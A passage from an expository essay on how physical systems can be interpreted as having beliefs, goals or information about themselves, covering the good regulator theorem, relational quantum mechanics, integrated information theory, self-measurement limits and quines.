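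The observer's *interpretation map* ψ assigns a belief to each state of the machine. More precisely, ψ(y) is a probability distribution over hypotheses about some hidden fact, such as which way a coin is biased. She also needs a model, φ(s|h), which gives the probability of the input s if hypothesis h is true. In the simple case where the hidden fact doesn't change, her interpretation is consistent if, whenever the input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

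ψ(y′)(h) = ψ(y)(h) φ(s|h) / Σₖ ψ(y)(k) φ(s|k),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses k. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. An input that the machine's attributed beliefs rule out places no constraint on the interpretation.

One of their examples is a counter that stores only how many more times it has received one input than another. Suppose the inputs are "heads" and "tails". An observer can interpret the counter as working out which of two biases a coin has, and here are the beliefs for two different pairs of biases:

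| Heads minus tails | Probability that the coin favours heads, if it lands heads 3/4 or 1/4 of the time | The same, if it lands heads 9/10 or 1/10 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | about 99% |

Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by three in the middle column and by nine in the last. Both interpretations are consistent, so examining the counter couldn't reveal which is correct. The observer can't adopt just any interpretation, though. If she read a higher count as greater confidence that the coin favours tails, the attributed beliefs would move the wrong way after every toss.

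An interpretation's consistency depends only on how the machine works, so the beliefs it attributes to the machine can be wrong about the world. If the counter's "heads" and "tails" came from a door that alternately opens and shuts instead of a coin, the observer could still interpret the counter as a reasoner that never notices the pattern. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine could favour one interpretation, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, as in teleosemantics.

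Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which its beliefs never change, and many machines have no other. One example is a machine with a finite number of states that can jump at random from any state to any other, whatever the input. The consistency condition requires an observer to assign the same belief to every state that the machine could be in after a given input. This machine could be in any of its states, so the observer must assign the same belief to all of them, and the machine can't learn anything. The observer therefore has much less freedom than Putnam allowed himself in interpreting a rock.

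### Adding goals

Interpretation maps make precise part of an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone takes the *physical stance* if she predicts a system from the laws that govern its parts, and the *intentional stance* if she predicts it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a cat's owner expects it to come when she opens a tin because she thinks it wants food and believes there is some in the tin. Dennett thinks we should treat a system as an agent if this improves our predictions.

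Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a different test. They assume we already know how the system works physically and ask whether we can consistently attribute beliefs and a goal to it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical problem in which a decision-maker seeks rewards without seeing the full state of the world. The system passes if its attributed beliefs follow Bayes' rule and its actions are the best given those beliefs and the goal. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation, so a physical system isn't an agent by itself.

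The hidden state and the rewards need to exist only in the mathematics. The actions must be the best ones according to the attributed model, but they may be poor in the actual world. Even a machine with no outputs, and so no real influence on its surroundings, can be interpreted as influencing them. Biehl and Virgo accept that their definition is restrictive because it requires perfect reasoning.

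### Why every good regulator can be said to have a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well is a model of it, but their theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built machines that perform tasks with no apparent model, such as small vehicles whose sensors connect almost directly to their motors. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that the claim holds for all good regulators if "is a model" is replaced with "an observer can interpret it as having a model".

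They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other. In each time step, an agent in state x takes the action r(x). The environment then moves from state y to a new state y′ and sends back a sensor reading s, following a rule e. Finally, the agent uses the reading to update its own state, following a rule u:

(x, y) becomes (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

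The observer chooses a *good set* G, which contains the pairs of agent and environment states that she counts as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* R, a nonempty subset of G in which every pair leads to a pair in R. Once the agent and environment are in R, they therefore stay in G forever.

The observer can now attribute beliefs to the agent. When it is in state x, she interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

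ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. They are consistent if, after each action and reading, the agent's new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading still allow. The new belief may also include other states, which amounts to forgetting something. By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when the beliefs ψ are consistent, at least one of them is not empty, and the agent always believes its goal is being met. The proof uses the fact that "R has no way out" means every environment state the agent considers possible leads to one it will consider possible next, which is what consistency requires.

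### A thermostat with two states

Suppose a thermostat's only states are "on" and "off". When it is on, the room warms by one degree per time step, and when it is off, the room cools by one degree. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19°C or below and "warm" at 20°C or above. A cold reading switches the thermostat on, and a warm reading switches it off. An observer counts 18°C to 21°C as good and picks the regulating set

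R = {(on, 18), (on, 19), (off, 20), (off, 21)}.

She therefore interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is at 18 or 19 when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change as follows:

| State and belief | After the room warms or cools | Reading | What the reading leaves | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On: 18 or 19 | 19 or 20 | cold | 19 | On: 18 or 19 |
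| On: 18 or 19 | 19 or 20 | warm | 20 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | cold | 19 | On: 18 or 19 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | warm | 20 | Off: 20 or 21 |

In every row, a perfect reasoner could work out the exact temperature from the reading. The thermostat has only two states for storing the result, so the observer has to interpret the thermostat as forgetting part of what it learned.

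She could also have picked another regulating set for the same thermostat. The smallest contains only (on, 19) and (off, 20), and under it the thermostat is certain of the temperature. Under the largest, the thermostat believes the room is at 18, 19 or 20 when it is on, and at 19, 20 or 21 when it is off. Each choice is consistent, and nothing in the thermostat favours one over the others.

The formula for ψ closely resembles Rosenschein's definition of knowledge, with R as the list of possible worlds. But the attributed beliefs can be false, because the actual world needn't be in R. If someone leaves the door open and the room cools to 10°C, the observer still interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is at 18 or 19°C.

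### Doorstops, detectives and self-regulation

Virgo and colleagues test the theorem on a doorstop, which regulates the position of a door. It has only one relevant state, so ψ gives it a single belief, that the world is in one of the states where the door stays open. The belief never changes, because the world stays within those states. The theorem holds, but the doorstop's model is trivial, and they see no need to take it seriously. At the other extreme, a detective solves a case by responding to clues, so the beliefs that an observer attributes to her change with what she has found out. Most of the apparent counterexamples from artificial life probably fall between the two.

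They accept that this weakens the theorem's practical lesson. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model. That no longer follows, because a doorstop also counts as having a model.

The good set can also concern the agent's own state. Virgo and colleagues point out that anything that successfully regulates itself can then be interpreted as having a model of its environment. Suppose a cold lizard will survive the night only if a sun-warmed rock is within reach. An observer who counts the lizard's survival as success can interpret the cold lizard as believing that one is within reach.

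The lizard regulates its own temperature, but the belief attributed to it is about its surroundings. The function ψ maps a state of the agent to states of the environment, so it never assigns the agent a belief about itself. By this theorem, a system can regulate itself even if the interpretation attributes to it no information about itself.

The same reasoning applies to a rock. Virgo and colleagues suggest that an observer could choose a goal less arbitrarily by counting every state in which the system still exists as good. Suppose a rock could last forever in some surroundings, but a cracked one would break apart in a hard frost. An observer who picks the largest regulating set can interpret the cracked rock as believing that no hard frost is coming, and a sound rock as having no opinion about frost. Unlike the doorstop's, the belief attributed to the rock depends on its state. So counting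 existence as the goal isn't enough to exclude rocks. That also requires a measure of how much the system's survival depends on its responses.

### What the world contributes

Flint asked Leong whether there was no objective difference between an ordinary rock from outer space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. Most people would say there is a difference, even if no one ever finds the artefact.

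Leong replied with a rough measure, which gives strings of symbols points for their importance and compares the points a program can extract from the object with the program's length. A short program could read the artefact, while a program that "read" the same facts from an ordinary rock would have to contain most of them itself. This is a real difference between the two objects, and it explains what is wrong with reading a chart into a rock. But someone still has to decide which strings are important, and Leong saw further difficulties, such as strings whose information overlaps.

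Virgo and colleagues similarly concede that the patterns that allow an observer's interpretation are a "real" property of the system, although she chooses where to draw the system's boundary, what to treat as its goal and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. For example, if the thermostat sticks in the "on" state, the room gets one degree warmer at every step and soon leaves the good range of 18°C to 21°C. There is then no regulating set, so the observer can't interpret the thermostat as keeping the room in that range. Virgo and colleagues also discuss removing the observer, either by studying every possible choice at once or by scoring the choices numerically.

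Samengo also thinks that the world plays a part as well as the observer. Life on Earth would have become more complex even if nobody had divided it into agents. An observer's description can also fail. If the demon sometimes stops working, an observer who thinks the gas wants to shrink will predict its behavior wrongly at those times. Miłkowski's *Correspondence Is Information* goes further and defends a theory on which semantic information is a kind of correspondence.

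The observer view has the most trouble explaining the observer, who is also a physical system. If a system has beliefs only when someone interprets it, then someone must interpret the observer, and so on without end. Samengo says that observing goals is itself a goal-directed activity, which brains evolved because it helps them predict the world. This is plausible as biology, but it explains observers by their evolution, and so relies on facts that were true before anyone described them. A more modest version avoids the problem by claiming only that the physical facts allow several interpretations. The examples of the counter and the thermostat support this version.

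### Separating a description from a system's own dynamics

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to distinguish the variables an observer uses to describe a system from those the system generates for itself. A cell contains an enormous number of molecules, but its behaviour depends on far fewer chemical signals. They call this *internal coarse-graining*, because the cell's own chemistry groups the detailed states together. The signals then limit what the molecules do, which they call *downward causation*, though they don't mean that the signals override the laws of physics. In their view, an agent needs both processes, connected in a loop that must come from the system's own organization and not from a designer.

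They also describe two gaps. The *internal gap* is the difference between what a system anticipates and what happens to it. For instance, *E. coli* turn down their genes for respiration when they get warmer, anticipating a fall in oxygen. If the oxygen doesn't fall, there is a gap. The *external gap* is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. When experimenters reversed the relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken the response, which a fixed model of their behaviour would not have predicted.

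Horibe and Suzuki classify several systems in this way:

| System | Groups its own detailed states? | Do the results constrain its parts? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | No |
| Mechanical governor on a steam engine | No | Yes | No |
| Neural network that only compresses data | Yes | No | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No, because its objective comes from outside |
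| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes, maximally |

The distinction would help with Flint's question if an investigator could find a system's own variables without choosing them herself. But some entries in the table are disputable. Horibe and Suzuki say that a stone has no large-scale variable of its own, yet its rigid shape limits where its atoms can go, and it isn't obvious why this doesn't count. The bacteria adapted over many generations, so the experiment reveals more about a lineage than about any single bacterium. Language models fail because of how they acquired their objective. Two systems that work identically could therefore differ in whether they are agents, much as Swampman's words would lack the meaning of Davidson's under a historical theory of meaning. Horibe and Suzuki also acknowledge that the statistical measures they would use to detect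 a system's own variables evaluate the system from outside.

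## What it means for information to be about the system that holds it

Most of the definitions so far compare a system's state with its surroundings. Flint also wanted to cover systems that learn about themselves. He imagines a computer that uses an electron microscope to build up a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer plainly learns something, but its mutual information with itself is just its entropy, as a rock's is. Flint concluded that this quantity is "constant over time" and so does not reflect the learning.

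Comparing a region with the whole system that contains it didn't help him either. Every bit of information about the region is also information about the whole, so the mutual information between them is always the region's entropy. In the discussion of *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, he accepted that digital abstraction layers don't solve the problem, for the same reason. He had thought they did, because they let him define self-knowledge as growing mutual information between a computer's high-level state and its detailed physical state.

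A commenter asked whether part of the computer would accumulate knowledge about the whole. A small example shows that this is a promising solution.

### A machine that copies its own wiring

Suppose a factory sets two switches in a machine's processor at random. The resulting wiring, W, has an entropy of two bits. The machine's memory, M, contains two random bits that are left over from an earlier job and independent of the wiring. The machine then inspects its wiring and overwrites its memory with the result.

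Before the copying, the pair of W and M has 16 equally likely states, and therefore an entropy of four bits:

I(M;W) = H(M) + H(W) − H(M,W) = 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

Afterwards M always matches W, so the pair has only four possible states:

I(M;W) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits.

Meanwhile, the machine's information with itself falls from four bits to two. By this measure, storing information about itself in its memory leaves the machine with less information about itself. The two missing bits are the old contents of the memory. As far as physicists know, the basic laws never erase the difference between one state and another, so the machine has to pass those bits to its surroundings, which means giving off some heat.

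So Flint's "constant over time" is true only if the machine's entropy doesn't change. It is true, for example, if the memory starts out blank. Here are both cases, along with one in which the machine fills a blank memory with the results of coin tosses:

| State of the memory | Memory and wiring | Machine and itself | Memory and whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
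| Random bits, after copying the wiring | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Blank | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Blank, after copying the wiring | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Blank, after recording coin tosses | 0 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |

Only the mutual information between the memory and the wiring tracks learning. Copying the wiring into a blank memory also raises the memory's information about the whole machine, but filling the memory with the results of coin tosses raises it just as much.

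The same commenter doubted that a region could have the same mutual information with the whole whether it determined everything else or was independent of it. The amount is the same, but its share of the machine's total information differs. The random memory accounts for two of the machine's four bits before the copying and both of its two bits afterwards. The share isn't a reliable sign of learning either, because the coin tosses raise it from zero to a half.

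Comparing parts of a system also allows for mistakes, which are impossible when the whole system is compared with itself. If the machine misread each switch one time in four, its memory would have only about 0.38 bits of information about the wiring, and some of its records would be wrong.

The comparison treats self-knowledge as an ordinary case of knowledge, so it raises the same problems as any other case. Flint would still ask why the diagram in memory is knowledge and the marks that the processor's heat leaves on the computer's case are not.

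### Four senses of "about itself"

Someone who says that a system has information about itself may mean only that the system's state is identical to itself. In this sense, any rock that could have been in more than one state has information about itself, regardless of what it does.

She may instead mean that part of the system has information about another part or about the whole. The machine's memory has this kind of information after the copying. A rock has it too, because its parts are rigidly connected. If one end of a long rock points north, the other end points south. A heap of sand has much less of it, since the position of one grain reveals little about a grain on the far side.

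A third possibility is that the system's present state has information about its own past. The width of a tree's rings reflects the weather, but their number reflects the age of the tree itself. Rocks keep similar records. When a crystal of the mineral zircon forms, it takes in uranium but almost no lead. Uranium-238 then decays, through a series of steps, into lead-206 at a known rate. If nothing has entered or left the crystal since it formed, its age is

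t = (1/λ) ln(1 + Pb/U),

where Pb/U is the number of lead-206 atoms for each remaining atom of uranium-238, and λ is the fraction of the uranium that decays per year, about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the crystal has 10 atoms of lead for every 100 of uranium, then

t = ln(1.1) / (1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 615 million years.

The ratio and the age are different variables, so they can stop being correlated. If a fifth of the lead has leaked out, the formula gives an age of about 500 million years. Geologists can often detect such a leak because it makes this age disagree with the one calculated from uranium-235, a rarer form of uranium that decays faster into a different kind of lead.

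A rock can have information about its past without a built-in clock. If its shape has barely changed in a thousand years, its present shape has almost complete information about its shape then. Melting the rock would destroy this information, but the rock's state would still be identical to itself. Like a tree with its rings, the rock has a record of its past but not the knowledge needed to read it.

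The philosopher John Perry described a fourth possibility in *Thought without Representation* (1986). He sees a cup of coffee, reaches out and picks it up. To do this, he needs to know where the cup is relative to him. Yet he isn't in his own field of vision, and no part of what he sees stands for him. How can seeing the cup then give him information about its relation to him?

Perry argues that a thought can *concern* something it doesn't represent. He imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel, never communicate with anyone elsewhere and have no name for their country. When one of them says that it is raining, the others close their windows and cancel their picnics in Z-land. Their belief concerns Z-land, but they don't need an idea of Z-land, because they never have to distinguish its weather from the weather anywhere else. Similarly, Perry's visual experience can guide his arm without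 representing him, because the eyes and the arm belong to the same person.

A reading of "two metres" from a go-kart's distance sensor means that the wall is two metres from that kart, although nothing in the reading stands for the kart. The kart can use the reading to brake. If it radios the reading to a control room that receives readings from twenty karts, it has to add a number to identify itself. The information then both concerns the kart and represents it.

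Esnaola argues that a thought can be about something it merely concerns, and that some philosophers have misread Perry as denying this. Whether a Z-lander's remark is true depends on the weather in Z-land, so the remark is about Z-land even though no word in it refers to the place. If this is right, a state can be about the system that holds it without containing any symbol for that system.

A rock satisfies the first three of these descriptions but not Perry's. On a sunny morning, its warm side has information about the sun's direction from the rock. But Perry is explaining how a thought can be true of its owner and guide her actions without mentioning her. The rock has no thoughts and doesn't use its warm side to guide anything, so its temperature can't be right or wrong about where the sun is. Flint's computer could satisfy all four descriptions. It wouldn't need a microscope to satisfy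 Perry's; for instance, it could shut itself down when a sensor reads "too hot".

### Information as a relation between two systems

Some physicists reject the idea that a system can have information about itself merely by being identical to itself. In relational quantum mechanics, one of several competing interpretations of quantum theory, physical quantities have values only relative to other systems. Rovelli's founding paper, *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (1996), compares this to velocity. His hand has a velocity relative to the lamp on his table, but none on its own. He calls the lamp an observer, so like Demski he counts every physical object as a possible viewpoint.

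Rovelli defines information as correlation, whether or not anyone intended it. *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016) measures it by counting states. If A can be in N_A states, B in N_B states and the pair in N_AB states, then their *relative information* is

log₂(N_A × N_B) − log₂ N_AB.

For example, each end of a compass needle can point north or south. Two unconnected objects would have four combinations, but the needle has only two, so each end has log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information about the other. *Relational Quantum Cosmology* (2015) gives the example of an unbroken pencil. Each end has information about the other because the two ends can be in fewer combinations of positions than two separate objects could. In this sense, a rock has information about itself, because its parts have information about each other.

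The relation between the whole rock and itself is different. Rovelli (2013), in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, maintains that the information relevant in physics always holds between two systems. Rovelli (1996) went further and claimed that "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself." He needed this claim to explain why two observers can describe a measurement differently. Suppose one observer measures a particle while another waits outside the laboratory. The outside observer can describe the particle and the first observer together, and predict that they will be correlated. The first observer can describe only the particle, because he is the system it is correlated with.

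Critics objected that the parts of an observer are obviously correlated, since her left hand is never more than two metres from her right. In *A response to the Muciño-Okon-Sudarsky's Assessment of Relational Quantum Mechanics*, Rovelli (2021) concedes that his old remarks about self-measurement were vague, and says that later versions of the theory replaced them with sharper definitions. But he rejects the example, arguing that the hands can be correlated "precisely because they are two", and that a single hand with nothing else around it would have no position.

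Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021), in *A reply to Rovelli's response to our "Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics"*, point out that Rovelli had allowed anything to count as a system, including a whole person with hands as internal parts. They add that every variable is always correlated with itself, because if we know its value, then we know its value. This is correct, and mutual information assigns the correlation a definite amount. But it is also, as they say, a tautology, so having information about itself in this sense means very little for a rock. Little disagreement remains once we separate the different senses in which a system can have information about itself. The hands are parts with information about each other, which Rovelli accepts, and he has good reason to think that identity isn't a physical relation like the one between a hand and a lamp.

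A more recent version of the theory avoids the problem by defining information between variables instead of whole systems. *Relative Information, Relative Facts* (Di Biagio and Rovelli, 2025) explicitly allows the two variables to belong to the same system. Under its definition, a variable B has information about a variable A if the two have any mutual information. If B's value always determines A's value, then A is a *fact relative to* B.

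Suppose you don't know whether Robert is at home or in his office, but you know that Mary knows. His location is then a fact relative to Mary but not to you. This doesn't require a mind, since Robert's location would also be a fact relative to his phone if he always carried it. By the same definition, the wiring of the copying machine is a fact relative to its memory, and it no longer matters whether we call the machine one system or two. If we put the same variable in both places in the formula, every variable is a fact relative to itself, which is the tautology again.

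Quantum theory adds a restriction that applies even within a single particle. Mutual information requires a joint probability distribution, and only compatible variables, meaning those that can be measured together, have one. An electron's spins along two perpendicular directions can't be measured together, so the mutual information between them is undefined. Di Biagio and Rovelli therefore associate a perspective with a set of compatible variables rather than with a whole quantum system.

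Physicists who favour relational approaches mostly doubt that a system has a quantum state relative to itself. *Why does the wavefunction 'collapse' in relational approaches to quantum mechanics?* (2026) argues that a system's state relative to an observer is whatever correctly predicts the results of that observer's measurements on the system. Since a system can't measure itself, a state relative to itself would have nothing to predict. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) treats it as an assumption that a system can't measure itself, because other physicists dispute whether the theorems Rovelli cites for this apply.

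If the assumption is right, a description of the world relative to a system leaves out that system, and so can't predict when that system will interact with anything, as *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* (2025) notes. The paper also raises doubts about whether observers in the standard version of the theory can know their own observations. It favors a version in which some facts aren't relative to anyone. If Alice has seen a particular result, that is a fact whatever state another observer assigns to her. Alice's memory can still be correlated with the rest of her, which is all that Flint's computer needs.

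### Information from a system's own perspective

Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It holds that the information that matters exists for the system itself, whether or not an outside observer receives it. A system's present state specifies which past states could have led to it and which future states could follow, and the theory measures how much the system does this as a whole.

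The measure is called *Φ* (phi). A device might have two lamps, each on or off, that swap states at every step. If the left lamp is now on and the right is off, then the left was off and the right was on one step ago, and they will be again at the next step. If all four earlier states were equally likely, the present state has two bits of information about the past.

The investigator now separates the lamps and replaces the signal between them with random noise. Neither lamp's state reveals anything about its own past any more, since each depended only on the other lamp. So the two bits belonged to the device as a whole. In a different device, each lamp simply keeps its state. The whole again has two bits of information about its past, but separating the lamps makes no difference:

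| Device | Information the whole has about its past | Information the separate lamps have about their own pasts | Lost by separating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lamp copies the other | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each lamp keeps its own state | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

These figures use an early version of Φ. Later versions also include the future and the contributions of smaller groups of parts, and they measure the loss in other ways. To calculate Φ for a larger system, an investigator has to try every way of dividing it and use the division that makes the least difference. Ten parts can be split into two groups in 511 ways and a hundred parts in more than 10²⁹, so nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a brain.

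A rock whose atoms stayed in place independently would be like the second device. Its present state would have complete information about its past but no integrated information, because each atom would have information only about its own past. Atoms in a real rock push on their neighbours, so they aren't independent. But when systems overlap, the theory counts only the one with the highest Φ, and its supporters generally regard things like rocks as aggregates, in which small groups of atoms score higher than the whole.

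The theory is also meant to eliminate the observer's choice of probabilities, which the observer view treats as unavoidable. To apply Tononi's measure, the investigator puts the system into each of its possible states, weights them equally, and sees what follows, regardless of what anyone expects or how often each state actually occurs. This is what it means to measure information from the system's own perspective. The investigator still has to decide what the parts are and how long a step lasts, and under the theory she should choose whatever gives the highest Φ.

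In Rovelli's 1996 paper, the statement that one system has information about another makes sense only relative to a third system, which could check whether they agree. For Tononi, the lamps specify their past whether or not a third system exists. But the two theories disagree less about the quantities than this suggests. Φ compares a present state with past and future states, and a whole with its parts, rather than a state with itself, and relational quantum mechanics allows correlations of both kinds. The theories disagree about whether such correlations give the system a perspective of its own, and calculating Φ doesn't settle that.

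The best-known objection to the theory is that some very simple systems have an enormous Φ. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a suitable network of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Even a flat square grid of identical gates can have a high Φ if it is big enough, because halving a grid of a million gates means cutting about a thousand links, and larger grids require more cuts, whereas a chain of any length can be split by cutting one link. According to the theory, a large enough grid would be more conscious than any person, which Aaronson considered a good reason to reject the theory.

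Tononi replied that such a grid would be conscious. He argued that a theory should start from the features of experience itself, and that our intuitions about which objects are conscious are unreliable. He asked Aaronson to consider staring at a blank wall. The experience contains no thoughts or objects and serves no purpose, but it has a rich structure, because the wall looks extended in space, with every spot next to other spots. Parts of the visual cortex are arranged like grids, and Tononi thinks this is why space looks as it does.

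This reply is consistent, but it weakens another argument for the theory. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons yet seems to contribute little to consciousness, and supporters point out that the theory can explain this because the cerebellum consists of many fairly independent modules. If agreement with ordinary judgements about the cerebellum counts in the theory's favour, it is hard to see why disagreement with them about grids shouldn't count against it.

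Even if the grid is conscious, the theory does not help much with Flint's computer. Φ depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and Tononi holds that conventional computers have very little of it whatever program they run. A computer could therefore draw a perfect diagram of its own processor without significantly raising its Φ, while a grid that has never recorded anything about itself could have a far higher Φ.

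## How much a part of the world can know about the whole

Flint's computer can draw an accurate diagram of its own processor because the processor and the file that stores the diagram are different parts of the machine. A diagram of the whole machine would have to include the file as well. This is sometimes possible, but it greatly restricts what the rest of the machine can be like.

### Counting states

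A memory of m bits has 2^m states, so it can tell apart at most 2^m states of anything, including the machine that contains it. The machine that copied its own wiring has two bits of memory and two bits of wiring, which makes 16 states in all. Before the copying, each state of the memory fits four states of the whole:

| Memory | Possible states of the whole machine (memory, then wiring) |
|---|---|
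| 00 | 00 00, 00 01, 00 10, 00 11 |
| 01 | 01 00, 01 01, 01 10, 01 11 |
| 10 | 10 00, 10 01, 10 10, 10 11 |
| 11 | 11 00, 11 01, 11 10, 11 11 |

A better code wouldn't help, because a two-bit memory has only four states. After the copying, though, the memory always matches the wiring, so the whole machine has only four possible states: 00 00, 01 01, 10 10 and 11 11. Anyone who reads the memory then knows the state of the whole machine, including the memory. In general, an m-bit memory can completely describe the whole that contains it only if the whole has at most 2^m possible states. The contents of the memory must then determine the state of everything outside it.

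Ordinary machines are nowhere near this. A one-kilogram laptop might store 10¹³ bits and contain more than 10²⁵ atoms, so storing even one yes-or-no fact about each atom would take a trillion times its capacity. But the bound limits only the amount of detail, so the laptop can easily store its own mass or the galaxy's.

Counting alone doesn't rule out complete self-description in an infinite system. In an endless list of bits, each even-numbered bit could repeat the bit at half its position, so that x₂ₙ = xₙ. The even-numbered bits would then reproduce the whole list, including themselves. But very few lists have this property, so complete self-description again rules out most states.

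### Observers inside what they measure

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proves without a counting argument that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or by chance.

The proof assumes that the observer is only a part of the system, meaning that at least two states of the whole leave her in exactly the same state. It also assumes that her conclusions about the whole depend only on her own state. She therefore reaches the same conclusion in both cases and can't tell which is actual. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) calls this obvious for classical systems, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

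Quantum theory provides less obvious pairs of states. Suppose an apparatus measures whether a particle's spin is up or down, and the two results are equally likely. If quantum theory applies to the apparatus as well, the pair ends up in a superposition:

(|up, "up"⟩ + |down, "down"⟩) / √2.

The words in quotation marks are the apparatus's records. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign gives a different state of the pair, and an even mixture of the two results, with no superposition, is a third. A physicist outside could distinguish these by measuring many such pairs. But quantum theory assigns the same state to the apparatus alone in all three cases, with a half chance of each record. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, concludes that the apparatus can't determine which case it is in, and may systematically mistake a superposition for a mixture.

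It is less clear whether this applies to a single measurement. In each run of a mixture, the apparatus has one definite record, so its state differs from the one it has in the superposition. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, Breuer therefore thought that the apparatus could distinguish the mixture from the superposition in individual cases. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* uses a different description of the observer's state, under which the theorem applies to individual cases too.

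An observer also can't settle for herself whether her observations are reliable. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out that she could ask a perfect observer, but she would then have to observe the answer correctly.

### Albert's automaton

In 1983, the philosopher David Albert described a quantum machine that seems to have information about itself that no outside observer could have. In a simplified version, the machine measures a particle's spin and records the result in its first memory cell, which puts the cell and the particle in the superposition above. The machine then measures the sign (the plus or minus in that formula) and records it in a second cell. The sign is certain to be plus, so this measurement doesn't disturb the pair.

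The machine now has two records, say "up" and "plus", and each correctly predicts what an outside physicist would find if she checked. But the two quantities are incompatible. If she reads the first cell and finds "up", the state becomes |up, "up"⟩, in which plus and minus are equally likely. She can therefore know the spin or the sign but not both. Having the machine report its records doesn't help, because reporting the first result to her has the same effect as letting her read the cell.

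This is consistent with Breuer's theorem. The second cell records a fact about the first cell and the particle but isn't part of that pair, so no record covers the whole machine.

Albert has to assume that measurement doesn't collapse a superposition into a single result. If it did, the sign would no longer be certain after the first measurement. But without collapse, the superposition contains both "up" and "down", and something has to determine which is the machine's actual record. Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, accepts that we can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities, but argues that we can't know both at once. If he is right, the machine has the right records but not the knowledge, like many of the systems in Flint's examples.

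*The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* speculates that such a machine could "understand" both a formal system and a truth that the system can't prove. This is at best a loose analogy, because a machine can have two accurate records without understanding a proof.

### Programs that contain their own text

It is much easier to store a complete description of one particular system than to distinguish all the states a system could be in. Consider this instruction:

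Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The instruction contains the same words twice, once as a command and once as the quoted text the command acts on. The quoted half doesn't have to quote itself, because following the command produces the rest.

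A quine doesn't examine itself, though. If someone changes "twice" to "two times" only outside the quotation marks, the instruction still produces the old text, so it no longer describes itself correctly. The original was accurate only because its author made the two halves match.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can have access to its own text. Let g be any procedure that a computer can carry out on a program's text p and an input x. By Kleene's *recursion theorem*, there is a program e such that, for every input x,

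e(x) = g(e, x).

A programmer can therefore include the instruction "get my own text" in a program and use the text in any computation. For example, the program can count its own characters or check whether its input is a copy of itself.

To construct e, we start with an operation D that pastes a program's text into itself. If q is a program with two inputs, D(q) is the program that runs q with q's own text as the first input:

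D(q)(x) = q(q, x).

We then write a program r that applies D to its first input before running g:

r(q, x) = g(D(q), x).

Finally, we let e = D(r), which gives

e(x) = r(r, x) = g(D(r), x) = g(e, x).

In this construction, the running program r corresponds to the unquoted half of the quine, and the copy of r that D pastes in corresponds to the quoted half. The theorem lets a program obtain its own text, which stays the same while it runs. The program still can't store the complete changing state of the computer, because the counting bound applies to that state.

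In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann used a similar method to show how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates any tape, and a controller, which runs the other two in order. The tape describes these three parts but not itself. The constructor reads the tape and builds a new set of parts. The copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate in the new machine. The new machine is then complete and can reproduce itself.

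Von Neumann worked this out in detail for a grid of cells with 29 possible states each, a forerunner of the Game of Life. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Damage to von Neumann's tape can produce a different kind of offspring, which carries an accurate copy of the damaged tape.

His automaton contains a complete description of its own construction and uses it, so it passes a test of accessible information that a rock fails. But it needn't perceive anything, compare alternatives or have any goal beyond what an observer reads into its reproduction. A system can therefore have and use a complete self-description without being an agent in any rich sense.

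### Predictions that make themselves false

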